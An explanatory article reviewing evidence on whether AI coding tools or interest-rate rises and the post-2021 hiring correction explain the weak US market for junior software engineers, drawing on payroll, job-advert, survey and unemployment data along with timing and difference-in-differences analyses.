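# How Much of the Weak Market for Junior Software Engineers Is Due to AI?

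## The hiring boom, the correction and the arrival of AI coding tools

Researchers define junior software engineers either by age, often 22 to 25, or by job level. American companies hired software staff unusually fast in 2021 and began to cut back in 2022, and the market for beginners has been weak since. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and many job seekers connect it to the weak market. In a 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, according to Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, a report for the US public radio network NPR. The economists Gaines interviewed disagreed about how much of the trouble comes from AI.

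Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, tracked monthly hiring at 5,414 large multinational firms. (Lindsey Raymond is at MIT. Eleanor Dillon is at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, whose coding tool they study.) Monthly technical hires rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of technical staff during 2021. The rate started falling in March 2022, and technical hiring was 29% lower in 2024 than in 2022. Technical hires include software, data, security and other engineers at every level of seniority, so the figures describe the wider market juniors were trying to enter.

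### Interest rates from 2020 to 2026

On 16 March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) cut its policy rate to a range of 0 to 0.25%. This is the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, and other borrowing costs tend to follow it. It stayed there for two years, the zero-interest-rate period or ZIRP. Then came monetary tightening. According to the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations*, a log of every change, the first rise took effect on 17 March 2022 and ten more followed. By 27 July 2023 the range stood at 5.25 to 5.50%, a climb of 5.25 points in sixteen months. (The log's dates usually fall a day after the vote, which is why some accounts put the first rise on 16 March.)

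The Federal Reserve's rate cuts began in September 2024 and ended in December 2025 at 3.50 to 3.75%, reversing only a third of the earlier increase. Rates stayed well above their 2021 level, so the fact that hiring remained weak after the cuts began is not much of an argument against interest rates as a cause. The Federal Reserve then raised the range to 3.75 to 4.00% on 16 September 2026, the first rise since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). It held rates in October, though two of the twelve voters wanted another rise, according to Dow Jones' *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). In early December, traders were betting on a rise to 4.00 to 4.25% at the following week's meeting, according to Reuters' *Fed rate hike seen next week, with two on tap in 2027* (2026).

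### The AI tools

GitHub, which many companies use to store and review their code, makes a coding assistant called GitHub Copilot that suggests the next line or a whole function as a programmer types. Copilot entered beta in June 2021 (SiliconANGLE, *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers*, 2022), and GitHub opened it to all individual developers on 21 June 2022 at $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). ChatGPT was free from the start, and in the first sample conversation in its launch post, a user asks for help with broken code (OpenAI, 2022).

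Large employers block staff from installing unapproved software, so an individual subscription does not mean the firm is using AI. GitHub (2022) started selling Copilot to its enterprise customers on 7 December 2022. IT Pro's *GitHub Copilot for Business launches with new features for securer code* describes the December version as a beta, and Raymond and Dillon count from January 2023. The one-month difference matters little for most purposes, because companies were slow to buy. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample had at least one Copilot licence. Individual use was ahead of company use, and GitHub (2022) said in a second announcement that Copilot had already helped more than a million developers.

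Coding agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of completing lines, arrived much later. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a preview on 24 February 2025 (Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*) and made it generally available that May with *Claude 4*. Raymond and Dillon date the business version of Claude Code to August 2025 and the enterprise version of Cursor, a rival tool, to October 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled in six weeks (quoted in Willison 2026).

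Coding agents therefore arrived nearly three years after technical hiring began to fall. They cannot have started the slump, though they could have deepened or prolonged it. Studies whose data end in mid-2025, as Raymond and Dillon's employment data do, mostly measure the effects of the older autocomplete and chat tools.

| Date | Event | Policy rate at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2020 | Near-zero rates begin | 0–0.25% |
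| June 2021 | Copilot beta | 0–0.25% |
| 17 March 2022 | First rate rise | 0.25–0.50% |
| 21 June 2022 | Copilot on general release to individuals | 1.50–1.75% |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | 3.75–4.00% |
| 7 December 2022 | Copilot on sale to enterprises (January 2023 in Raymond and Dillon) | 3.75–4.00% |
| 27 July 2023 | Rates peak | 5.25–5.50% |
| 19 September 2024 | First cut | 4.75–5.00% |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code preview | 4.25–4.50% |
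| May 2025 | Claude Code on general release | 4.25–4.50% |
| 11 December 2025 | Last cut | 3.50–3.75% |
| 16 September 2026 | Vote to raise rates again | 3.75–4.00% |

When ChatGPT came out, the Federal Reserve had already raised its benchmark interest rate by 3.75 percentage points in under nine months. Anyone who compares hiring before and after the release is therefore also comparing a period of low interest rates with one of high rates, and needs a way to separate the two effects.

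### The candidate causes

Higher interest rates make companies and their investors less willing to pay now for software that will earn money later. Some firms hired more people from 2020 to 2022 than they later judged they needed, so they would have slowed recruitment even without AI. A US tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid it. Universities were producing more computer science graduates, so there were more applicants for each opening. Remote work may make beginners less attractive to employers because, as Deming told Gaines, they are harder to train from afar. AI tools may also let experienced engineers do work they used to hand to juniors.

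Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also blames trade uncertainty and slower immigration for the trouble young graduates in general have finding work, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*.

### What "due to AI" means

To say that part of the slump is due to AI is to compare the real world with one that nobody can observe, in which the same years passed without AI. Hiring in that imaginary world is the counterfactual. AI's effect is the gap between it and the hiring that took place. Raymond and Dillon split the fall in hiring in this way, which in words comes to:

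total fall = (earlier hiring − later hiring without AI) + (later hiring without AI − actual later hiring)

The second bracket is the part of the fall due to AI. Suppose a company hired 100 juniors in 2022 and 60 in 2024, and would have hired 70 in 2024 without AI. Hiring fell by 40, of which other causes account for 30 and AI for 10, so AI's share is a quarter.

That share depends on the starting year, even if everyone accepts the 70. Suppose the same company hired 80 juniors in 2019, before the boom. Measured from 2019, the fall is only 20 and AI still accounts for 10, so its share rises to half. Readers therefore need to know the starting year to interpret any percentage of the decline attributed to AI.

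The shares attributed to each cause can also add up to more than 100%. A company under pressure from high interest rates might buy a coding assistant to save on salaries. Without the high rates it would not have bought the tool, and without the tool it would have kept hiring, so the same lost job counts fully toward both causes.

How much of the weak junior market is due to AI also depends on which of AI's effects are counted. Employers can need fewer juniors because they use AI tools, or they can delay hiring because they expect the tools to improve, even if the tools don't help much today. But a world without AI would also lack AI spending, which Reuters reports has been a key driver of business investment in 2026, and the jobs that spending supports. Most studies measure something narrower, such as the effect of a firm buying one coding tool. Raymond and Dillon say their design cannot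 separate AI's effects through other channels from those of interest rates, over-hiring and tax.

### Hires, headcount and unemployment

"AI has hurt junior engineers" could mean that companies are hiring fewer of them, that fewer of them have jobs as engineers, or that more graduates are out of work. Each of these can be true while the others are false, but people often treat them as the same claim.

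Hires are the people a company takes on over a period, and headcount is the number it employs at one moment. A company with 100 junior engineers might lose 30 a year to promotions and departures and hire 30 replacements. If it hires only 20 the next year, hires fall by a third but headcount falls by only a tenth, to 90. Because headcount includes people hired in earlier years, studies of headcount will tend to show a slump later than studies of hires, and make it look milder. Job postings are a looser measure than either, since a company can advertise a vacancy and never fill it.

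Unemployment is an even less direct measure of hiring by software firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York puts the rate for recent graduates at 5.7% in June 2026, against 4.1% for all workers, as Gaines reported. The recent-graduate rate covers people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher in any subject. Even the rate for computer science graduates could rise while software hiring held steady, if there were more graduates, or stay flat while hiring collapsed, if the people turned away found work in other fields.

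### Exposure, adoption and difference-in-differences

Nobody can observe what the job market would look like without AI, so researchers look for a comparison group that AI affected less. They commonly sort people into groups in one of two ways.

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Brynjolfsson's team at Stanford uses exposure scores with payroll records covering 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'It's not going away'*). Because the score applies to the whole occupation, a programmer counts as highly exposed even if their employer has never bought an AI tool. AI adoption is the observed purchase or use of AI at a particular firm. Raymond and Dillon measure it by Copilot licences, and a study by the finance company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which Gaines also covered, measures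 it by AI spending at more than 21,000 US firms.

Comparing occupations by AI exposure and comparing firms by AI adoption can both mislead. Exposed occupations may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Slok argues that the sectors most exposed to AI are also the most sensitive to interest rate rises, while Brynjolfsson answers that the most rate-sensitive work, such as construction, has the lowest AI exposure. Adoption is difficult to interpret because firms choose it. The early adopters in Raymond and Dillon's sample were larger and were already hiring more people before Copilot existed, so a simple comparison can make it seem that AI creates jobs when growing companies are just quicker to buy software.

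The standard tool for both is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same time. Here is a made-up case:

| Junior hires per year | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (high exposure) | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Another field (low exposure) | 50 | 40 | −20% |

Hiring in the other field fell by 20% with little AI in it, so we assume software hiring would also have fallen by 20% without AI, from 100 to 80. It actually fell to 60, which leaves a gap of 20 hires, half of the total fall of 40. If we use head counts instead, the other field lost 10 hires, so software would have fallen to 90 without AI and the gap would be 30. Researchers usually use percentages or logarithms, which suit groups of different sizes, but the choice changes the result.

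The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel in the years before. Suppose that two years earlier software had hired 60 juniors and the other field 45. Software then had a much bigger boom, from 60 to 100, and afterwards fell back to 60. The calculation above would attribute the end of that boom to AI. A gap that was already opening or closing before the supposed cause arrived is called a pre-trend, and it is the most common reason to distrust a study of this kind. A steady gap beforehand is reassuring, but some other shock could still hit software harder at the same time as AI.

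Raymond and Dillon show how misleading such comparisons can be with real firms. They compared companies that eventually bought Copilot with companies that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the others, the eventual buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1%, but their technical headcount ended up 6.7% higher, so AI seems to cut jobs by one measure and add them by the other. The boom explains much of the contradiction. The eventual buyers had hired more heavily in 2021, so their hiring had further to fall, and they kept most of the people they had hired. The hiring gap between the two groups was already closing, and the headcount gap already widening, before ChatGPT came out.

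## Measuring how far junior software hiring has fallen

No official US statistic measures how many junior software engineers companies hire, so researchers use job adverts, payroll records, a government household survey, online career profiles and graduate unemployment instead. Payroll records come closest, and they show the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 falling by about 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Most of the other series cover software workers of every age or young graduates in every field, and a couple of them have risen.

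### Job postings

The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of US adverts for software development jobs, with February 2020 set at 100. The index stood at 72.14 on 1 May 2026, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* on FRED, a public database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research arm, reported that in June 2026 software adverts were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while adverts for all jobs were back at theirs.

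Measuring from February 2020 shows a smaller fall than measuring from the peak, because the boom came afterwards. Software vacancies more than doubled by 2022, the biggest rise of any field, according to The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). The index therefore peaked above 200, and its mid-2026 level is more than 60% below that. Measuring from early 2025 shows a recovery. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software adverts had risen almost 15% since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025, while adverts for all jobs fell 7%. The size of the recovery also depends on the exact starting date. On 7 February 2025 the index was still dropping and stood at 66.04, according to FRED, and from there to 1 May 2026 it rose only 9%.

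Junior roles made up little of the increase in software job adverts between May 2025 and May 2026. Senior roles made up 71% of it, which leaves 29% for junior and mid-level roles together. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase, and many of those were also senior.

Indeed's index excludes jobs that firms fill without advertising, for instance by keeping on their interns. Adverts may also be becoming less reliable evidence of hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites work by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. Such adverts could account for some of the rise since 2025.

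Lightcast, a labour market data company, collects adverts daily from more than 220,000 online sources, removes duplicates, and uses the job title and description to classify each advert as junior, intermediate or senior. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) uses 238 million of its US adverts from September 2019 to August 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, a group that includes software, junior and senior adverts fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior adverts levelled off sooner. If employers had cut back on hiring beginners in particular, junior adverts should have fallen faster. But the result covers the whole group of occupations, not software alone, and the data end before most of the senior-led recovery in adverts on Indeed. Iscenko and Curto Millet both work for Google, which sells AI tools, though anyone with access to Lightcast's data could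 check the count.

The US Labor Department's own count of job openings reached 7.7 million in October 2026, the most since May 2024, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026). That count covers the whole economy and sorts openings by industry, not occupation, so it doesn't count software jobs separately.

### Payroll records

The 20% fall in young developers comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson's team at Stanford uses the records of full-time staff at firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Unlike job adverts, each record represents a job that someone actually holds and includes that person's age.

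The main sample includes only firms that appear every month, so it misses juniors hired by any company founded since January 2021. Very few firms in it have under ten employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave, but they still worry that some of the missing young workers have moved to companies outside the data. The main sample also excludes part-time staff, and freelancers don't appear in payroll data at all.

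In June 2026, headcount of 22 to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI was 12% below its November 2022 level. That group includes accountants and customer service staff as well as developers. Headcount of young developers had already fallen further than that a year earlier, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the team has since changed how it assigns people to occupations.

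Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers fill the gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records. Without this filling, the 12% fall becomes 8%. If they fill only from earlier records, it becomes 7%. All three methods show a fall, but a few percentage points of any ADP figure depend on how the data was cleaned.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared ADP with the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in employment growth between young workers in the most and least AI-exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in ADP and only 2 in the survey. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the sectors that include software publishers and contractors, the gap was 23 points in ADP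 and 21 in the survey. ADP therefore looks like a better guide to software than to young workers in general.

### The household survey

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey the US government uses to calculate the official unemployment rate. It covers the self-employed and people at tiny firms, whom ADP mostly leaves out. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses it to track "coders", meaning workers of any age in occupations where programming is an important skill. These occupations account for about 3.7% of US employment.

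Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before November 2022 and has grown by about 1% a year since. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero. In other industries it fell from 3.9% to 1.9%.

The total number of coders was still rising slowly while the number of young developers fell by a fifth. If, for example, one coder in ten is aged 22 to 25, a 20% fall in that group takes only 2% off the total, and 3% growth among everyone else more than offsets it. People can therefore use accurate data to argue either that AI has hurt software jobs or that it hasn't, depending on whether they cite the number of young developers or the total.

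The CPS includes too few young software workers to show reliably how far junior hiring has fallen. When the Stanford team split the survey by age and occupation, the results were mostly noise. The raw counts also understated growth in total employment from March 2023 to March 2024, at 0.3% compared with 1.2% in the government's survey of employers. Taken at face value, they would show slowdowns in many occupations where none happened. Crane and Soto avoid this by taking only the coders' share of employment from the CPS and applying it to the employer survey's total.

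### Programmers and software developers

Official US statistics put most people who write software under one of two headings, "computer programmers" and "software developers". In the CPS, programmers made up 0.29% of all employment in 2022 and developers 1.37%, so there were nearly five developers for every programmer.

Programmers and software developers both write code, although the names suggest that this is mainly the programmers' job. O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what each job involves, has a task list for software developers that is about designing software and meeting clients, and it gives the occupation no programming score. Crane and Soto estimated the missing score from the task list and got a fairly low number. They overrode it because developers' own descriptions of their duties include a great deal of coding.

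A headline about the collapse of "programmer" jobs therefore covers about a sixth of the two groups combined, and those jobs may not have been lost. If employers retitled a fifth of their programmers as software developers without changing anyone's work, the number of programmers would fall by 20% and the number of developers would rise by 4%, but no jobs would disappear. This would also make the growth in developers look stronger than it is. Adding the two groups together removes the problem, and Crane and Soto's "coders" include both.

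Official statistics count programmers and software developers separately, but "programmer" does not mean "junior", and a graduate's first job could fall in either category. ADP's payroll data have the same split because ADP sorts its roughly 7,000 standard job titles into the same official occupations.

### Online career profiles

The Ramp study of AI spending uses workforce data from Revelio Labs, which collects it from online professional profiles. A profile names the employer and lists a person's jobs in order, so researchers can follow someone from firm to firm and match each firm to what it buys. The Stanford team can't match firms to their purchases because ADP makes the firms in its data anonymous.

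Profiles are self-reported, which is their weakness. Some people never make one, others update it months after changing jobs, and a graduate who has not found work may have nothing to add. The definition of "junior" can also matter. One study of remote work and junior hiring relied on the seniority level Revelio assigns to each role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues re-ran it using age instead and got a different result. They list the change of definition as one possible reason.

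LinkedIn reported in July 2025 that entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic level, compared with 18% for hiring overall (cited in Iscenko and Curto Millet). These figures cover all fields, not just software, and show that entry-level hiring fell only five percentage points more than hiring overall.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

The New York Fed puts unemployment among recent graduates in all subjects at 5.7%, up from the 4.8% that Iscenko and Curto Millet quoted in January. They also gave a rate of 7.4% for all workers aged 22 to 27, so recent graduates were still less likely to be unemployed than young workers overall.

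Even an unemployment rate for computer science graduates alone would leave out those who have given up looking for work. Graduates who go back to university can also distort the figures. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* notes that employment rates fall when more young people choose to study, even if nobody has failed to find a job, and suggests excluding students from the calculation.

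### How the choice of series changes the answer

| Series | Who or what it covers | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Software adverts, all levels | 27.5% below February 2020; up almost 15% since February 2025 (June 2026) |
| Lightcast, in Iscenko and Curto Millet | Adverts in the most AI-exposed occupations | Junior and senior down roughly in parallel since spring 2022 (August 2025) |
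| ADP, young developers | Software developers aged 22–25 | About 20% below late 2022 (July 2025) |
| ADP, in Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25, most AI-exposed occupations | 12% below November 2022 (June 2026) |
| CPS, in Crane and Soto | Coders of all ages | Growing about 1% a year, down from 4.9% |
| LinkedIn | Entry-level hiring, all fields | 23% below the pre-pandemic level (July 2025) |
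| New York Fed | Recent graduates, all subjects | 5.7% unemployed (June 2026) |

News reports often combine these series. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put a 15% rise in software listings and a 20% fall in young developers' employment into one headline. These figures match the Indeed rise since February 2025 and the ADP fall up to July 2025, so the headline seems to combine changes from two mostly different periods. The two numbers therefore don't show adverts for senior engineers rising at the same time as jobs for beginners disappear, although that can happen and Indeed's breakdown suggests it.

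### How ageing shrinks the youngest group

The ADP series has a quirk that would exist even without AI. Workers leave the 22 to 25 group when they turn 26, and in a profession like software almost the only way to join it is to be hired as a beginner. Older groups also gain workers as younger colleagues age into them.

Iscenko and Curto Millet illustrate this with an imaginary profession that has the same number of workers, say 100, at every age from 22 to 65. The profession stops hiring for a year and lays nobody off. Everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds join, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 people to 300, a fall of 25%. The group aged 26 to 30 loses its 30-year-olds but gains the former 25-year-olds, so it stays the same size. The same is true of every older group, so a freeze that applied to all ages appears in the statistics as a decline only among the youngest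 workers.

A full freeze is extreme, but a smaller and longer cut does the same thing more slowly. Suppose the profession takes on 70 beginners a year instead of 100 and keeps doing so:

| | Age 22 | Age 23 | Age 24 | Age 25 | Total | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | – |
| After 1 year | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 370 | −7.5% |
| After 2 years | 70 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 340 | −15% |
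| After 3 years | 70 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 310 | −22.5% |
| After 4 years | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 280 | −30% |

Hiring falls once, in the first year, and then stays flat, but headcount falls for four years in a row. Someone watching only headcount would think the problem kept getting worse. The group aged 26 to 30 does not shrink until the fifth year, so healthy headcount among slightly older workers is weak evidence that employers have singled out beginners, at least in the first few years.

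It takes a cut of about this size to match the real figure. By July 2025, roughly 32 months after late 2022, the imaginary profession would be down 20%, the same fall as among young developers in the ADP data. Raymond and Dillon found a 29% fall in technical hiring across all levels of seniority, close to the 30% in the example. A general slump in hiring could therefore account for most or all of the fall in the number of young developers, without employers treating juniors any differently from seniors. This arithmetic is rough, because some people start at 24 or leave the profession at 23, and Raymond and Dillon's sample of firms differs from ADP's. AI could still be one of the reasons that hiring fell.

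A hiring boom has a delayed effect of the same kind. If the profession takes on 130 beginners a year for two years and then goes back to 100 a year, the group aged 22 to 25 numbers 460 at the end of the boom and stays there for two years. Over the next two years, the boom recruits turn 26 and the group shrinks to 400, a 13% fall even though hiring has been at its normal level since the boom ended. The large intakes of 2021 and 2022 were due to leave this age group in about 2025 and 2026.

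Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown could hit young workers in AI-exposed jobs harder. More of those jobs require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, while a warehouse worker may have started at 18. But they reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs below the rate needed to replace those who leave or age out of the group, and did not do this for other groups. They also find a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs among 18 to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the two kinds of job rely on new hires to a more similar extent.

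The replacement-rate argument is the weaker of the two. Any group that shrinks has taken in fewer people than it lost, so the argument mostly restates the decline. It would also hold if hiring in exposed jobs had fallen further for some reason other than AI, which is what Iscenko and Curto Millet believe. The evidence on 18 to 21-year-olds and on jobs without degrees is better, because ageing should not produce a gap there. However, the 18 to 21 sample is smaller and more volatile, and this evidence is of limited help for software because so many developers start after university. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by the same team, explicitly states that the fall in young developers' employment has various causes.

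### Fewer hires or more layoffs

The number of young developers could fall because companies hire fewer of them or because companies push out the ones they have. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the people in each age group who joined or left a firm during the year, and divided each count by the group's headcount a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young workers, the departure rate fell at least as much in the most AI-exposed jobs as in the least exposed, but the hiring rate fell more in the most exposed jobs.

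Economists describe this as a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Companies keep their staff but add few new people, fewer workers switch jobs, and newcomers struggle to get in (St. Louis Fed, *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*, 2026). For example, a firm with 100 engineers might lose 20 in a normal year and hire 20 to replace them. If the market cools and only 8 leave, the firm might replace 6. Headcount falls just 2% and nobody is forced out, but graduates and other job seekers have 70% fewer openings to apply for.

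The "low-fire" description may fit software less well. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, called the technology sector "low-hire, some-fire" in an autumn 2025 report that CIO Dive covered. The ADP figures can't rule that out because they don't separate resignations from layoffs. If resignations fell sharply, layoffs could have risen without increasing total departures. The Stanford team cites a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs.

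## Dating the decline against interest-rate rises and AI releases

The timing test compares the month when hiring of junior engineers began to fall with the dates of interest-rate rises and AI releases. If companies began cutting back before they had useful AI tools, or any reason to expect them, something else started the slump.

Matching the decline to interest-rate rises or AI releases is difficult because one event can affect different data series at different times. Headcount reacts late to a hiring freeze, so job adverts should fall before payrolls do. The date also depends on whether a researcher looks for when software adverts or employment began to fall, or when they began to fall faster than in other occupations. Software adverts might peak simply because adverts in general did, and only a widening gap points to a cause particular to software.

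### Job adverts

Iscenko and Curto Millet sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using the same scores as the Stanford team, and tracked the Lightcast adverts for each fifth. Both junior and senior adverts in the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022 and dropped sharply through the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out more than seven months after the peak. Raymond and Dillon counted hires instead of adverts, and their figures also started falling in March 2022.

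Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that young workers' employment fell too soon after ChatGPT's release for AI to be the cause. By June 2023, almost half of the eventual fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened. For AI to have caused this, companies across the country would have had to decide within about six months that a chatbot could replace beginners, then rebuild their workflows and settle data-security questions. The tools for doing so barely existed. OpenAI did not let other firms build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, with privacy assurances for companies, on 28 August 2023. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with 250 or more staff reported using AI to produce goods or services.

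That argument is weaker for software than for the economy as a whole, because programmers adopted AI early and a survey average across all large businesses is a poor measure of AI use in engineering departments. The spring 2022 peak is stronger evidence that AI did not start the decline. Copilot was still in beta then, and companies could not buy it until December.

A peak shows when a series turned, but not whether jobs exposed to AI turned differently from others. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), by three New York Fed economists in Liberty Street Economics, measures that difference. It also uses Lightcast adverts, but its exposure score comes from Anthropic and rates a task higher if people already use AI to automate it. The paper runs an event study, which repeats a difference-in-differences comparison for every quarter and plots the results relative to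 a reference quarter, here the last one before ChatGPT's release.

The gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI began to open before 2022, showed no clear further break after ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023. If AI had opened the gap, it should have stayed near zero until late 2022 and widened afterwards. Within the exposed occupations, junior adverts did not fall relative to senior ones. The economists conclude that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main driver.

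Their date also counts against interest rates as the cause, because the Federal Reserve only began raising them in March 2022. Rate rises could explain a gap that opened before 2022 only if firms were acting in anticipation. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who blame monetary tightening, also found that job adverts for occupations exposed to AI fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. Employers may cut recruitment for these occupations more than for others in any shock.

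### Unemployment claims

Unemployment records give a similar date. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) estimated what they call unemployment risk, the chance that a worker in a given occupation is claiming benefits. They combined employment figures with monthly counts of unemployment insurance claimants in each state, grouped by last occupation, from January 2015 to October 2025. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute helped fund the work.

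Workers in AI-exposed occupations normally have a 20 to 80% lower risk of unemployment than other workers. Their advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when many of them could work from home. It began to shrink sharply in early 2022, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. Risk in the most exposed occupations rose from early 2022 and stabilised in the quarters after ChatGPT came out, whereas a decline started by ChatGPT would have begun after its release.

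Frank and colleagues also used an algorithm to find break dates in the monthly data instead of choosing them. It found a break in April 2022 for all five exposure groups. Only the three most exposed groups had a further break, between April and June 2023. Risk flattened or fell from then on, although a later break found only in exposed jobs might suggest an effect of AI.

The break dates are somewhat suspect. The algorithm could not place two breaks less than twelve months apart, and for the most exposed fifth it found them exactly twelve months apart, in April of 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023. This suggests that the dates reflect the twelve-month minimum as well as the data.

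The team then checked whether interest rates could account for the shrinking advantage. Their regressions let the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations vary with the policy rate. In the simplest version, unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation is 66% lower than in an unexposed one when the rate is zero, but only 19% lower when the rate is 5%. That difference is enough to account for the narrowing without AI. Adding terms for exposed occupations in the period after ChatGPT's release raised R², the share of the variation in unemployment risk that the model explains, by less than 0.001.

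Without the interaction, the same data seem to show a large AI effect, with unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation rising by about 80% relative to an unexposed one after ChatGPT's release. Including the interaction makes the estimate negative and no longer statistically significant.

The figure of 0.001 does not measure the size of AI's effect. When two possible causes rise together, the one already in the model accounts for the variation they share, so adding the other raises R² only by what is left. Reversing the order also adds little, with R² rising from 0.395 in the model with a ChatGPT term but no interaction between exposure and the policy rate to 0.399 in the full model.

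The policy rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, October and November 2022, so the data contain almost no period when rates were high and ChatGPT was unavailable. Frank and colleagues note this and do not claim that their regressions identify causes.

The claims data also miss most new graduates looking for their first job, because people usually qualify for unemployment insurance only after losing one. In the ADP records, the number of young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. Unemployment claims could therefore stay low even if entry-level hiring collapsed.

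Frank and colleagues studied graduates using 10.6 million online career profiles from Revelio Labs. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less successful at getting the jobs most exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had been at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. For the class of 2021 it appeared in the first few months after graduation, during the hiring boom and well before the first rate rise, so neither ChatGPT nor monetary tightening can explain a shortfall that early. Recent graduates were also under-represented in better-paid jobs of all kinds, so their difficulties were not confined to AI-exposed work.

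In a few states, though, unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. These states include California and Washington, where much of the American software industry is based. Frank and colleagues accept that timing cannot rule out a contribution from AI there.

### Sweden's seven-month gap

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised its rate in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) use this gap to separate the effects of interest rates and AI. They compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI with the rest, using 4.6 million adverts from Sweden's largest recruitment site, covering 2020 to early 2026. Their model estimates how the difference between the two groups changed from April 2022 onwards, and any further change from December 2022.

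After the rate rise, adverts for exposed occupations fell about 12% relative to other occupations (0.127 on a logarithmic scale, p under 0.01). After ChatGPT's release they fell a further 6% or so (0.062, p = 0.11). If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. In jobs that people can do remotely, the ChatGPT estimate was practically zero.

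The timing in these figures favours interest rates, but the result depends on the exposure score. When Lodefalk and colleagues switched to the score that the Stanford team uses, their estimates were −0.022 after the rate rise and −0.096 after ChatGPT, and only the second was significant. The two scores put 85% of occupations in the same quartile, so differences over the other 15% were enough to change the apparent cause from interest rates to AI. When the researchers allowed occupations to follow their own time trends, neither event had a significant effect under either score.

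The gap may also have opened before both events. Lodefalk and colleagues compared January to March 2022 with May to November 2022 and found no link between an occupation's AI exposure and how far its adverts fell. They take this to mean that exposed occupations are not unusually sensitive to interest rates. But it could also mean that much of the 12% drop, which they measure against 2020 to early 2022, happened before the Riksbank raised rates.

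Employment followed a different timetable. Using tax records that cover every employee in Sweden, the team compared jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed jobs at the same employer. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, the employment gap between the two groups stayed close to zero through 2023. Relative to the less exposed jobs, employment in the more exposed ones was 2.9% lower in the first half of 2024 and 5.5% lower by the first half of 2025. Among workers over 50, it was 1.3% higher.

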